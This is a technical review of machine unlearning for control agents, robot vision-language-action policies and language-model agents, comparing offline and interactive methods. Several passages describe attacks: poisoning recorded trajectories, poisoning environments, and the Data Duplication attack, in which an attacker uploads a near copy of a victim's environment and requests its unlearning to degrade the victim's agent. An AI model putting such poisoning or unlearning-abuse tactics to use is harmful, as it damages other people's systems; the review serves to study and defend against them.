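Two papers from the security conference NDSS 2025 make an agent forget by lowering the reward it can expect in chosen states while keeping it steady in all others. Gong and colleagues compute their edit, TrajDeleter, entirely from recordings. Ye and colleagues send the agent back into the environment it should forget, or train it in an altered version of that environment. Because both groups treat forgetting as a deterioration in performance, their papers are probably the closest thing to a comparison of offline and interactive unlearning for control agents. The comparison is loose because neither group ran the other's method and the tasks differ. Most of Ye and colleagues' agents choose among four moves in many small environments, whereas Gong and colleagues' simulated robots apply continuous torques to their joints in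 a single environment.

### TrajDeleter's two phases

TrajDeleter starts from copies of the trained policy π and its value function. The forgetting phase lasts 8,000 training steps. At each step, TrajDeleter draws one batch of trajectories from the retain set R and another from the forget set F, then adjusts the new policy π′ to raise the objective quoted earlier, which is the average value of π′ in retained states minus λ times its average value in forgotten states. In the main experiments, λ is 1. To do this, TrajDeleter computes the advantage of each recorded action, which is its value minus the average value of the actions that π′ would take in the same state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in retained states and less likely in forgotten states.

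After each change to the policy, the program refits Q to the recorded steps, using the equation Q(s,a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)] and the true rewards, even for the forget set. The expected reward in forgotten states falls indirectly, because the policy now picks actions with low Q-values. Suppose the delivery company applied this to its cycle-lane trips. At the corner where the routes part, the recorded rewards still give the cycle lane a high value, so the update steers the robot toward something with a lower value. That could be the pavement or a wall, because the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

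Convergence training follows for 2,000 steps and uses only the retain set. The program adjusts the new value function to reduce

E over (s,a) in R of ‖Q_π′(s,a) − Q_π(s,a)‖

where Q_π is the original agent's value function, which stays fixed. It also keeps fitting the new value function to the recorded rewards, and improves the policy using the result.

This phase has a weakness when the aim is deletion, because its target is the old agent, which learned from the forget set. If the cycle-lane trips taught the delivery robot that cycle lanes are worth entering everywhere, its old values on retained streets reflect that lesson too. Convergence training then pulls the new values back toward the old ones, which would not happen to a robot retrained without those trips.

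The objective suggests why the forgetting phase can't run alone. Because the same policy collected both sets, the states in F are on average much like those in R. With λ = 1, the two averages therefore nearly cancel, whatever π′ does. The remainder is mostly the difference between the trajectories in F and those in R, so little in the objective rewards the robot for walking well. A larger λ should make the robot walk worse, because the downward push then outweighs the upward one. The results for the walking task fit this explanation. Average return fell from 3,955 at λ = 0.25 to 3,436 at λ = 1.5, while forgetting did not improve.

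### The convergence theorem

Gong and colleagues support the second phase with a convergence theorem from earlier research on value estimation. It assumes that the dataset contains a diverse range of states. More exactly, if μ(s) is how often state s occurs in the dataset and ν(s) is how often a policy visits it, then for any policy that training might produce,

ν(s) / μ(s) ≤ C for every state s

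Under this assumption, they bound the error after k rounds of training:

‖Q_k − Q\*‖∞ ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) · √(2ACε) + γᵏ · R_max/(1 − γ)

Here Q\* is the best achievable value function, A is the number of possible actions, ε is the error in fitting the values, and R_max is the largest reward. The R_max term shrinks to zero as training continues, but the square-root term does not.

The bound can be loose. With the invented values γ = 0.99, four actions, C = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows an error of up to 89 after endless training, in a task where no value can exceed 100. The bound is not finite for the simulated robots, because their actions are continuous and A is therefore infinite. The ratio is also infinite for any state that a policy can reach but the dataset lacks.

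Even a tight bound would only concern the stability of training and would not guarantee that the forgotten trajectories have lost their influence. Gong and colleagues treat the original policy as approximately optimal, so the theorem describes how training returns to good performance. Ye and colleagues use a similar theorem to argue that their own training converges.

### Tests on three simulated robots

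The three tasks are Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops; Half-Cheetah, which runs; and Walker2D, which walks on two legs. In each, the robot should move forward as fast as possible. Gong and colleagues took about two million recorded steps per task from a public collection and trained agents on them with six offline reinforcement learning algorithms. They tested two removal rates, 1% and 5% of the trajectories, for a total of 36 combinations of task, algorithm and rate.

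They compared TrajDeleter with full retraining and with two methods that need less compute. Fine-tuning continues to train the old agent on the retain set alone. The random-reward method assigns random rewards to the trajectories to be forgotten, then fine-tunes the agent on the altered dataset. To measure forgetting, they counted how many of those trajectories their auditor still flagged as training data. The auditor recognises only about 80% of the trajectories an agent did train on, so these counts are rough.

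| Method | Still flagged, Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 2.7% | 0.55% | 1.9% | 199–223 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% | 3.2–3.7 |
| Random rewards | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% | 3.2–3.5 |
| TrajDeleter | 7.35% | 0.45% | 9.45% | 3.2–3.4 |

The three faster methods save time by taking 10,000 steps each, compared with a million for retraining, so they all finish in about the same time. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning without the removed trajectories, the auditor still flagged half to three quarters of them, which suggests that an agent may not forget data just because training stops using it.

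Forgetting also depends on how long the first phase lasts. On Hopper, the auditor flagged 78.1% of the removed trajectories after 2,000 forgetting steps and 52.4% after 4,000. The share fell below 10% only at 6,000 steps.

TrajDeleter's averages don't show that it clearly failed with one of the six algorithms, PLAS-P. For agents trained with PLAS-P, the auditor flagged 40.5% and 47.5% of the forgotten trajectories on Hopper at the two removal rates, and 51.6% and 60.7% on Walker2D. It flagged almost none for the other five algorithms. The four PLAS-P cases account for nearly all of the flagged trajectories in the table's last row.

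Gong and colleagues suggest that the auditor's low recall for PLAS-P agents on Hopper may explain the result, but low recall would make the flagged share too low, not too high, because the auditor would miss trajectories an agent did learn from. On Walker2D, the auditor's recall for PLAS-P is about as good as for the other algorithms, and it flagged only 1.4% and 4.3% after retraining.

The cause may be how PLAS-P agents choose actions. The policy outputs a code, and a separate network, trained on the dataset to produce plausible actions, turns the code into torques. If unlearning changes the policy but not that network, the agent may be unable to choose actions very different from the recorded ones. But another of the six algorithms, BCQ, also uses a network that imitates the dataset, and TrajDeleter worked on it without trouble.

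### An offline edit with a live test

The edit can be made without an environment, but Gong and colleagues needed a simulator to show that it leaves the robots competent. They trained agents from five random seeds in each setting, ran them for 100 test episodes and found that average returns stayed close to those of retrained agents. A hospital could compute the same edit from its treatment records, but it would have to treat patients to get comparable figures.

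The differences in some settings were also larger than the averages suggest. With an algorithm called BEAR and 1% of the data removed, the unlearned Walker2D agents earned 2,265 on average and the retrained ones 3,181. In other settings, TrajDeleter did better than retraining. A developer who had only recordings would not know whether the unlearned agent was better or worse than a retrained one.

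When Gong and colleagues left out convergence training in an ablation, the agent's returns fell sharply, which a developer relying on the auditor could miss. On Hopper, average returns fell by 1,297 with 1% of the data removed and by 1,272 with 5% removed, out of roughly 3,400. On Walker2D, they fell by 509 and 576. The auditor's results for the forgotten trajectories hardly changed. It recognised 9.6% fewer of the retained trajectories on Hopper, but this would have been only a weak sign that the agent had lost more than a third of its return.

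On Half-Cheetah, leaving out convergence training raised average returns by 284 and 122. So this second phase does not always help, and only live runs showed where it was needed.

Gong and colleagues also used live runs to measure the effect of poisoning. They replaced the actions in some trajectories with 1.5 times their mean value, which cut returns by 37% on Hopper, 7.0% on Half-Cheetah and 18.8% on Walker2D. Corrupting 1% of the trajectories did nearly as much damage on Hopper as corrupting 5%. After TrajDeleter, returns on Half-Cheetah and Walker2D were 1.6% and 0.9% higher than those of agents trained on clean data.

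This is a good result for repair, but it depends on knowing which trajectories are poisoned. Both phases of TrajDeleter also train on the clean retain set, so some of the recovery may come from extra training on good data. Gong and colleagues could have measured how much by fine-tuning the poisoned agents on the clean trajectories alone, but they report no such test.

Gong and colleagues also taught and removed the same trajectories up to ten times in a row. Returns stayed within 4.0% of the original agents' returns, so repeated edits did not substantially degrade their performance. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that poor performance on a trajectory does not guarantee that an agent has forgotten it.

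### Exploring at random, then lowering value

In decremental reinforcement learning, the simpler of Ye and colleagues' two methods, the agent first takes a fixed number of random steps in the environment it should forget. The steps are random because the trained policy would reach its target quickly and collect too few samples. Ye and colleagues then fine-tune the agent's value function to reduce the sum of the two norms from their definition of deterioration, which measure the size of the values in the forgotten environment and the change in values everywhere else. They can't check every state outside the forgotten environment, so they sample evenly from the other environments.

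Most of their agents are deep Q-networks, which take the action with the highest estimated value, so changing the estimates immediately changes the policy. TrajDeleter instead changes the policy and keeps fitting the values to recorded rewards.

The loss depends only on the values at states, not on rewards or next states. Its first half pulls the values of all actions toward zero, so the actions end up with similar values and the agent starts to wander. This would explain how the method can work in the grid world, where returns were already negative and moving the estimates toward zero raises the estimated value of many states, even as the actual return falls. After such an edit, the value function no longer predicts the agent's return.

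### Altering the environment and training inside it

Engineers might poison a grid world by adding false obstacles or moving the target. Formally, when the agent takes action a in state s, it observes a false next state ŝ′ instead of the true one. The agent then learns a policy that suits the poisoned grid world but fails in the real one.

A second learning program decides which alterations to make. It treats the agent's current policy as its own state and a change to the environment as its action. In each round i, it receives the reward

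R_i = λ₁ · Δ(π_i, π′) + λ₂ · Σ π_i(s,a) r(s,a)

where Δ measures how much the agent's action probabilities in the forgotten environment differ between the current policy π_i and the updated policy π′. The sum runs over sampled states in the other environments and measures how well the agent still performs there. An alteration therefore scores well if it changes what the agent does in the target environment without harming it elsewhere. The program makes an alteration, lets the agent learn in the result, collects its reward and tries again.

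For this method, the engineers need both live access and control over what the agent observes. Controlling observations takes a few lines of code in a simulator, but on a real pavement the delivery company would have to feed false camera images to a robot driving among pedestrians.

### What the live methods achieved

In the main grid-world test, Ye and colleagues made agents unlearn one of twenty environments. The agents then took longer routes and earned lower rewards in that grid, but the researchers report little change in most of the others. They found the same pattern in a simulated household and in a three-dimensional maze where the agent collects keys. Enlarging the grid from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 squares widened the gap between rewards before and after unlearning, since a wandering agent can stray further in a larger grid. Unlearning did not noticeably reduce performance in five environments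 that the agents had never seen.

Both methods were about ten times faster than retraining. Forgetting one environment took 18.8 seconds with decremental learning and 20.2 with environment poisoning, compared with 198.6 for retraining from scratch. Forgetting ten environments out of a hundred took 64.8, 73.6 and 746.3 seconds respectively. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on roughly a tenth of the samples that retraining used.

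In the simulated film recommender, each user counts as an environment. Decremental learning reduced the departing user's reward, which comes from film ratings, from 41.42 to 20.03, and environment poisoning reduced it to 18.25. Recommendation accuracy for the remaining users fell only slightly, from 91.52% to 90.89% with decremental learning and to 91.43% with environment poisoning.

Ye and colleagues call this kind of unintended damage over-unlearning. They think decremental learning is prone to it because environments resemble one another, so lowering performance in one can lower it in others. The half of the loss that protects the other environments may also take effect only after the agent has lost useful skills. They argue that environment poisoning avoids the problem because the agent learns something new instead of being made to lose what it knows. Results from two of the retained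 grid-world environments support this, since steps and rewards there stayed almost unchanged with environment poisoning but not with decremental learning.

The results for the recommender were different. Environment poisoning, the supposedly safer method, did less harm than decremental learning to accuracy for the remaining users, but it reduced their average reward more. That reward fell from 39.9 to 37.17 (about 7%) under environment poisoning and to 38.82 (about 3%) under decremental learning.

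Ye and colleagues' theoretical argument also overlooks that environment poisoning changes how often an agent visits each state. They claim that poisoning leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged because it alters only the transitions and keeps the same states, actions and rewards, but their own formula for this distribution includes the transitions. An agent that trains among false obstacles will spend its time in different places, and what it learns there can overwrite older skills.

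### The untested offline versions

Ye and colleagues propose running both methods on stored samples in a single paragraph of their paper, and they report no experiments with either version. For environment poisoning, engineers would alter the states and rewards in the samples to imitate a changed environment. *UBA-ORL* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit unlearning, describes Ye and colleagues' work as applying only to online reinforcement learning and TrajDeleter as the offline method.

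For decremental learning, that classification seems too strict. The loss needs only states, so a program can compute it from labelled recordings just as well as from new exploration of the environment. Exploration does add variety, which matters most when the log comes from a finished agent and consists mostly of efficient routes. A log from early training may already contain plenty of wandering. If engineers lowered the values only along the efficient routes, the agent might still find its way from an unusual starting point.

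A baseline in the same paper comes close to a test. Ye and colleagues stored labelled samples from all environments and used them to retrain an agent from scratch, without further interaction. Training reduced the usual squared error in the value estimates for samples from the retained environments and increased it for samples from the forgotten one. The resulting agent did much worse in the forgotten environment and remained effective in the others.

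So labelled recordings can produce deterioration, at least in small simulated tasks. But the baseline differs slightly from the proposed offline method, because reversing the sign favours wrong estimates, whether too high or too low, instead of specifically lowering them. It also took 197 seconds, almost as long as ordinary retraining. As with TrajDeleter, the researchers learned how badly the agent performed by running it.

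The offline version of environment poisoning is harder to judge. Gong and colleagues' objection to the live method doesn't apply, because writing a false next state into a recording requires no environment. The closest evidence comes from their random-reward method, which also edits recordings and trains on the result. It left between 28% and 52% of the trajectories flagged and lowered returns by 11.4% on average. This gives little reason for optimism, although false transitions may affect training differently from false rewards.

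In an appendix, Ye and colleagues adapt decremental learning to a single recorded trajectory, which brings it closer to TrajDeleter. The loss lowers Q(s,a) for the states and actions in that trajectory and holds the other values steady, so the agent may choose a different, good action in the same state. The method's aim is therefore closer to non-reproduction than to general deterioration. In the grid world, the agent received less reward along the forgotten trajectory and continued to do well on the others.

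### When somebody asks to remove a near copy

Lowering an agent's estimated values in one environment can also worsen its performance in a similar one whose owner did not request unlearning. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker builds a near copy of a victim's environment and uploads it to a site where developers find training environments. Once an agent has trained on both, the attacker asks the agent's owner to make it unlearn the copy, hoping that the agent will fail in the original too.

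An exact copy would be easy to detect, so the attacker trains a program to generate a disguised one. The program searches for an environment where the trained agent earns nearly the same reward as in the original but the transitions differ. In the grid world, this means changing individual squares. The owner compares environments by cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two lists of numbers are.

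Ye and colleagues measured the agent's average reward in both environments after the owner had complied with the request:

| Method | Reward in the copy | Reward in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.42 | 53.55 |
| Retraining from scratch | 52.05 | 51.53 |
| Decremental learning, exact copy | 41.38 | 42.21 |
| Decremental learning, near copy | 43.62 | 47.55 |
| Environment poisoning, exact copy | 40.25 | 41.45 |
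| Environment poisoning, near copy | 42.14 | 48.67 |

When the request named a near copy of an environment, decremental learning lowered the reward by 9.8 in the copy and by 6.0 in the original, or about 60% as much. With environment poisoning, the drop in the original was only about 43% of the drop in the copy. But when Ye and colleagues trained the agent with a different algorithm, DDPG, environment poisoning harmed performance in the original slightly more than decremental learning did.

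The protective half of the loss, which samples states from the retained environments, can't fully prevent this when the environments overlap. If the copy is exact, one half of the loss pushes a state's values toward zero while the other half pushes the same values back to where they were. If the copy is only close, the states differ, but a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

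Better detection helps only if the owner then refuses the request. Ye and colleagues tested an owner who identified the duplicate perfectly and made the agent forget both environments. Under decremental learning, the reward in the original fell to 43.12, which is the outcome the attacker wanted. Leaving the original out of the training data while making the agent forget the copy had almost the same effect, with a reward of 43.25. Refusing protects the victim, but it also turns away people with honest requests.

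The damage can occur without an attacker. Two flats in the same building may have identical floor plans. If one family asks the maker of a household robot to remove their data, an edit that makes the robot clumsy in their flat could also make it clumsy in the other.

Retraining largely avoids this harm because the agent relearns the original environment, which stays in the training data. The retrained agent still earns 52.05 in the copy, which Ye and colleagues again count as a failure to unlearn. By the deletion standard this is not a failure, since the neighbours' data can legitimately teach the robot to move through both flats. Even when Ye and colleagues excluded both environments from retraining, the agent earned 50.65 in the copy and 51.22 in the original.

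## Editing robot policies from recorded demonstrations and failures

TrajDeleter and decremental learning both work by lowering estimated values, but many robot policies learn by behaviour cloning and have no value function. Li and colleagues point out that TrajDeleter's approach doesn't transfer to a policy cloned from scratch. An offline edit of a cloned policy has to use either the loss that measures how well the policy copies or the signals inside its network.

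For a robot that follows written instructions, the copying loss is

L_BC = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₀…oₜ, l) ]

where l is the instruction, o₀…oₜ are the observations so far, and E averages over the recorded demonstrations. The loss is low when the policy gives the recorded actions a high probability. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. One of them, OpenVLA, writes each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes words. Another, π0.5, starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements, so it uses a different loss with the same purpose.

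### Gradient ascent and continued training

Gradient ascent changes the weights so that L_BC rises on the forget set. If OpenVLA gives a recorded token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.7. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. The loss has no maximum, so ascent can keep changing the weights long after the robot has stopped choosing the action.

The loss also doesn't depend on what the robot does instead. For a single token, an ascent step raises the score of every other token in proportion to the probability it already had, so the replacement is usually the policy's previous second choice. For the delivery robot at the corner, that might well be driving on the pavement. A bigger problem is that a trip with a cycle-lane shortcut consists mostly of good driving, and ascent on the whole recording makes the robot worse at that too.

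Continued training on the retain set avoids this damage, but it may change the policy too little. Wang and colleagues tried it on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned two routes to its goal. After brief training on the wanted route alone, the robot took that route in 49.0% of runs, compared with 50.0% before. A policy that already copies the good demonstrations well has little left to learn from them, so each training step changes it only slightly. Results vary between policies. Continued training almost fully repaired Li and colleagues' larger robot model, but raised the smaller one's success only from 5 to 9 of 20 trials.

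### Redirecting the robot before it commits

Wang and colleagues' own method, MoRE (short for Mode Redirection), changes the bad behaviour only at moments when the robot could still do something else. They first train a small classifier to recognise modes, such as the two ways of passing a knife. For π0.5, its input is an average of the activations in the last layer of the network's language model. For smaller policies, it is the observation together with the movements that the policy predicts. The classifier then stays fixed while a program adjusts the policy to reduce

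L = E over good samples of L_BC + γ · E over selected bad samples of L_red

L_red = −log q(S)

where q(S) is the total probability that the classifier gives to the acceptable modes S, and γ is a small weight. The classifier's input depends on the policy's weights, so the program can calculate which changes to the weights would raise q(S). After the edit, the developer discards the classifier, and the robot runs at its original speed.

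The program corrects a bad sample only if the classifier gives its bad mode a probability below one half. Early in a handover, the arm's movements are compatible with either way of passing the knife. Once the gripper has closed on the handle, the robot can only offer the blade, and pushing it toward the other mode would mostly spoil the movement. The program would likewise correct the delivery robot as it approaches the corner, not halfway along the cycle lane. On a simulated task of pushing an object around a wall, the success rate was between 80.3% and 80.7% for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7, but fell to 72.7% when Wang and colleagues corrected every bad sample.

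Across four simulated tasks, MoRE raised success by an average of 44 percentage points, using fewer than 500 training steps per edit. On the four-legged robot, success rose to 84.3%, and the edit almost eliminated the unwanted route. But the robot then failed to reach its goal in about 15% of runs, whereas before the edit it had always reached it by one route or the other.

Wang and colleagues also tested the knife handover on a real robot arm. After they edited the policy to favour handle-first handovers, the robot completed the handover in 15 of 20 runs, but three of those 15 were still blade-first. The researchers describe MoRE as a way to control modes, not as a certified safety layer.

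MoRE can use the policy's own rollouts if the original demonstrations are gone. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block by one of two routes, editing with 100 labelled rollouts gave 88.0% success, compared with 98.3% with 96 demonstrations. The 88.0% is an average of 98% for edits toward the right-hand route and 78% for edits toward the left. Pathak and Krishna count MoRE among the methods that work with a fixed dataset, and this is still true when it uses rollouts, because they are all recorded before the editing begins.

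Li and colleagues use a more direct version of redirection. At the states where bad demonstrations diverge from good ones, they look up good recorded actions and train the policy toward those. This works only if the good and bad demonstrations share some situations before they diverge. In a simulated task where the bad demonstrations were wrong from start to finish, only 3.65% of the editable frames met the conditions. This was below the 5% minimum Li and colleagues had set in advance, so they did not apply the method.

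### Editing selected parts of a large policy

A bad habit in a VLA can have several causes. Suppose a robot is told "pick blue cup" and grasps the red one. Its visual encoder, which processes the camera image, may confuse the cups. The projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, may link the wrong object to the word "blue". Or the language model may have learned to reach for red cups. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) therefore edits these three parts one after another, and only in selected layers.

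To choose layers in the encoder and projector, they compute

φ = ‖g_f‖ / (‖θ‖ + ε) · (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

where θ is the layer's weights, g_f and g_r are the gradients of the copying loss on the forget and retain sets, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and α is an adjustable exponent. The first factor is high if small changes to the layer strongly affect the behaviour to be forgotten. The second is near zero if the two gradients point the same way, because raising the loss on the forget set would then raise it on the retain set as well. For the language model's layers, Ranjan and Polyzou use the simpler ratio ‖g_f‖ / (‖g_r‖ + ε).

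They then train small adapters, which are extra weights added to the chosen layers, to minimise

L_retain + λ₁L_feat − λ₂L_forget − λ₃L_mismatch

The two terms with minus signs push the policy away from its old behaviour. L_forget is ordinary gradient ascent, and L_mismatch measures how far the new action probabilities on the forget set have moved from the original ones. The other two terms limit the damage. L_retain trains the policy to copy the retain set and stay similar to the original policy there, while L_feat keeps the internal visual signals steady. Ranjan and Polyzou also apply L_feat to a boundary set of scenes or instructions that resemble the forgotten ones but should keep their behaviour. Where gradients conflict, the program removes the part of one that directly opposes another.

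With OpenVLA and recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations, the policy edited with VLA-Forget succeeded in 78% of tasks and behaved unsafely in 5% of safety tests. The policy edited with gradient ascent behaved unsafely just as often but succeeded in only 40% of tasks. On a block-pushing benchmark, the success rate was 69% with VLA-Forget and 22% with gradient ascent.

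The edit still reduced accuracy in predicting retained actions by 21 percentage points, compared with 45 points under gradient ascent. The results tables give no success rate for the unedited policy, so it is unclear how much ability the robot lost in practice. The four rival methods are also approximate, so comparing against them does not show how close the edited policy comes to a retrained one. Ranjan and Polyzou state that VLA-Forget offers no formal guarantee of erasure.

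The evidence for editing all three parts is thin. Editing the projector and language model gave 77% success and 6% unsafe behaviour. Adding the visual encoder changed each figure by one point, but results typically varied by one to three points between random seeds. The edit held up fairly well under compression, which makers use to fit a policy onto a robot's computer. When Ranjan and Polyzou stored the weights with four bits each, unsafe behaviour rose from 5% to 8%, compared with a rise from 5% to 16% for a policy edited with gradient ascent.

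### SOUL: suppressing the signals that accompany a fault

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, repair robots that continue a task as if an earlier step had worked, which they call state hallucination. For example, an arm closes its gripper on empty air, moves the empty gripper across the table and opens it over the plate. State hallucination can occur at the grasping, transporting or placing stage. A grasp that touches the object but slips does not count.

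Their method, SOUL, starts by sorting rollouts of the faulty policy into clean successes (CS), failures with hallucination (HF) and failures without hallucination (NF). Rollouts that succeed despite a hallucination belong to none of these groups. In simulation, the labels come from the true positions of the robot and object.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then rewrites the policy's internal activations as a list of 4,096 features, of which at most 100 are active at once. Such features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. Lee and colleagues measure each feature separately in different regions of the camera image, such as the gripper and the target object. For every pair of region and feature, they take its peak activation in each rollout and average the peaks within each group. Writing these averages as m_HF, m_CS and m_NF, they compute two scores:

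s_hall = m_HF − ½(m_CS + m_NF)

s_succ = m_CS − ½(m_HF + m_NF)

A high s_hall means that the pair is more active in hallucinated failures than in the other two groups, and a high s_succ means the same for clean successes. To choose what to suppress, they combine these scores with the difference between the two kinds of failure:

s_forget = s_hall + (m_HF − m_NF) − s_succ

Written out, this is 2.5·m_HF − 1.5·m_CS − m_NF. Activity in clean successes therefore counts against a pair more heavily than activity in ordinary failures, which makes sense for an edit that should leave working skills alone. Lee and colleagues select the five pairs with the highest s_forget as the set F to suppress, and the five with the highest s_succ as the set R to strengthen. They then train the policy with

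L_forget = E over HF samples of (1/|F|) · Σ z²

L_retain = −E over CS samples of (1/|R|) · Σ z

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

where z is the present activation of a pair, the sums run over F and R respectively, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The autoencoder and the policy's original weights stay fixed, and only small adapters change. Neither loss contains an action. L_forget also has a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent, because it can go no lower once the selected features are inactive.

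Lee and colleagues tested SOUL on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Plus, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, and on π0.5 in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. All the tasks involved picking up an object and placing it somewhere.

| Policy | Runs with hallucination | Task success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
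| π0.5, original | 40.0% | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| π0.5, gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| π0.5, SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Averaged over the two settings, SOUL reduced hallucination from 55.0% to 33.5% of runs and raised clean success from 27.5% to 52.2%. Most of the gain in clean success came from OpenVLA. Gradient ascent nearly eliminated task success and made hallucination more common. With π0.5, it disrupted the recorded sequence without replacing it with useful behaviour. The robot closed its gripper on nothing in 60% of runs but never transported or placed the missing object.

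The choice of image regions matters a lot. When Lee and colleagues selected features from the whole image at once, clean success averaged only 38.3%. The simulators supply the regions automatically, but for a real robot somebody has to mark them by hand.

On a real Franka arm, Lee and colleagues ran 50 rollouts across both models and several visual conditions. Clean success rose by an average of 20 percentage points, and failures with hallucination fell by 22. These tests are small, but the changes were in the same direction as in the simulations.

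Lee and colleagues also found that, on average, 89% of previously successful runs and hallucination-free steps stayed that way after the edit. The edited policy succeeded on 40% of the runs that had failed. Some of the 11% loss may be due to chance, because a policy such as π0.5 starts from random numbers and can fail on a second attempt even without an edit. Running the original policy twice would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

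SOUL's rollouts came from the policy that needed repair, so somebody had to run the faulty robot and record its failures. A developer with only the original human demonstrations lacks the examples of hallucination that the method needs. Sorting rollouts by outcome would also fail for the delivery company, because its cycle-lane trips count as successes. A person would have to label the shortcuts.

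Gradient ascent was the only other unlearning method in the comparison. Lee and colleagues say they know of no established unlearning baseline for robot policies, although VLA-Forget had appeared in April 2026. The main comparison also omits continued training on the clean successes, which would have shown how much of the improvement depends on the features.

### Does the policy need a replacement action?

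The failures of gradient ascent suggest that training a policy only away from bad actions does not specify which actions should replace them, and that successful recordings can. SOUL's results support this less than they seem to. When Lee and colleagues removed L_retain, so that training only suppressed features, clean success still averaged 48.3%. Suppression alone therefore produced about 21 of the 25 points gained.

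One likely reason is that the original policies could already do the tasks and sometimes succeeded cleanly. If a narrow edit weakens the signals that accompany the fault, the policy's existing skill can replace the faulty behaviour. Successful recordings still helped determine which features to suppress, because every version of the forget score subtracts activity in clean successes. When Lee and colleagues chose the features using s_hall alone, with L_retain restored, clean success was 47.7% and hallucination rose from 33.5% to 39.9%.

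Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RedFlow*, provide a more direct test. They do not call their method unlearning, but it repairs a robot policy offline from a mixture of its own good and bad rollouts. Each rollout consists of chunks, which are short sequences of movements. RedFlow scores a chunk by how much the task advanced around it and whether the whole rollout succeeded. It also groups chunks in which the robot had a similar posture and had reached a similar stage of the task. A bad chunk then gets a replacement from the good chunks in its group:

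a* = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(Aᵢ/κ)

Here aᵢ is a good chunk, Aᵢ is its score, and κ controls how strongly the best chunks dominate the average. During training, the policy imitates all chunks in proportion to their quality, moves away from bad chunks until it is a set distance from them (suppression), and moves toward a* where one exists (correction).

Yan and colleagues removed suppression and correction separately and together on three sets of simulated tasks. The figures are success rates:

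| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 63.6% | 61.6% | 48.6% | 57.9% |
| Weighted imitation | 63.8% | 62.8% | 70.4% | 65.7% |
| Imitation and suppression | 70.4% | 64.4% | 55.6% | 63.5% |
| Imitation and correction | 70.8% | 66.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| All three | 75.8% | 70.4% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

On average, suppression without a replacement did slightly worse than no suppression, while suppression with a replacement added 3.7 points to imitation and correction. But the average depends heavily on the Goal tasks. On the other two sets, suppression helped even without a replacement. Training away from bad actions can therefore help without a recorded alternative, but less reliably than with one.

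Tests that left out some of the recordings support the same conclusion. Average success was 68.0% without the low-quality rollouts and 62.4% without the high-quality ones. The high-quality rollouts therefore helped more, though the method worked best with both.

Training with poor replacement targets can work worse than training with none. When Yan and colleagues also assigned targets to bad chunks with no good chunk in their group, success fell to 61.0%, below the 63.5% for training without targets. Averaging good actions can also produce a bad one. If some recorded trips pass a lamp post on the left and others on the right, their average runs into the post. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a* is not guaranteed to be right for every chunk in a group with several good ways to proceed.

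MoRE's redirect loss steers the policy towards acceptable modes. Yet when Wang and colleagues used this loss without imitation of good demonstrations, the four-legged robot took the wanted route in only 27.0% of runs and reached its goal by either route in only 53.0%. A classifier can accept movements that resemble the right mode but don't complete the task. Recorded good actions are more informative because they did complete it. The effect was milder in VLA-Forget, where success fell from 78% to 64% when Ranjan and Polyzou removed the retain term.

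None of this shows that recordings are better than letting the robot try again. Lee and colleagues did not compare SOUL with any interactive fine-tuning, although suitable methods exist. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Hi-ORS, in which people can correct the robot as it works and the program trains only on episodes that earn a good reward.

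Yan and colleagues compare stored rollouts with live interaction on the Spatial tasks. RedFlow reached 75.8% success with 1,536 stored rollouts, while three interactive methods needed between 13,312 and 24,576 fresh ones to reach the same level, or 8.7 to 16 times as many. That difference would save a lot of robot time if every rollout had to run on a real robot. But the comparison counts rollouts only until the interactive methods match RedFlow's score, so it doesn't show how much further interactive training could have improved the policy.

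## Fresh rollouts against recordings in language-model agents

The closest to a direct comparison of stored and fresh rollouts for unlearning comes from language-model agents, since RedFlow's results are about improving a robot. Shi and Wang (September 2026) compared methods that train on the recorded rollouts to be forgotten with methods that also let the agent act again, using the simulated household ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. Each target task has at least one recorded rollout that the agent should not repeat, so the aim is non-reproduction.

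### Learning from a group of attempts

Shi and Wang build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models by trial and error. GRPO needs no value function. The current policy attempts the same task several times, and the program compares the attempts with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. If four rollouts earn rewards of 10, 0, 10 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, so the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Training then makes the actions in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed rollouts less likely. If all four rollouts earn 10, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

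GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. It tracks the ratio of each action's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio has moved a set distance in the intended direction, the action stops contributing to updates until the next batch.

This procedure has no step that removes a particular rollout. The planted microwave episode gets as much reward as any other success, so the reward does not lead GRPO to make it less likely.

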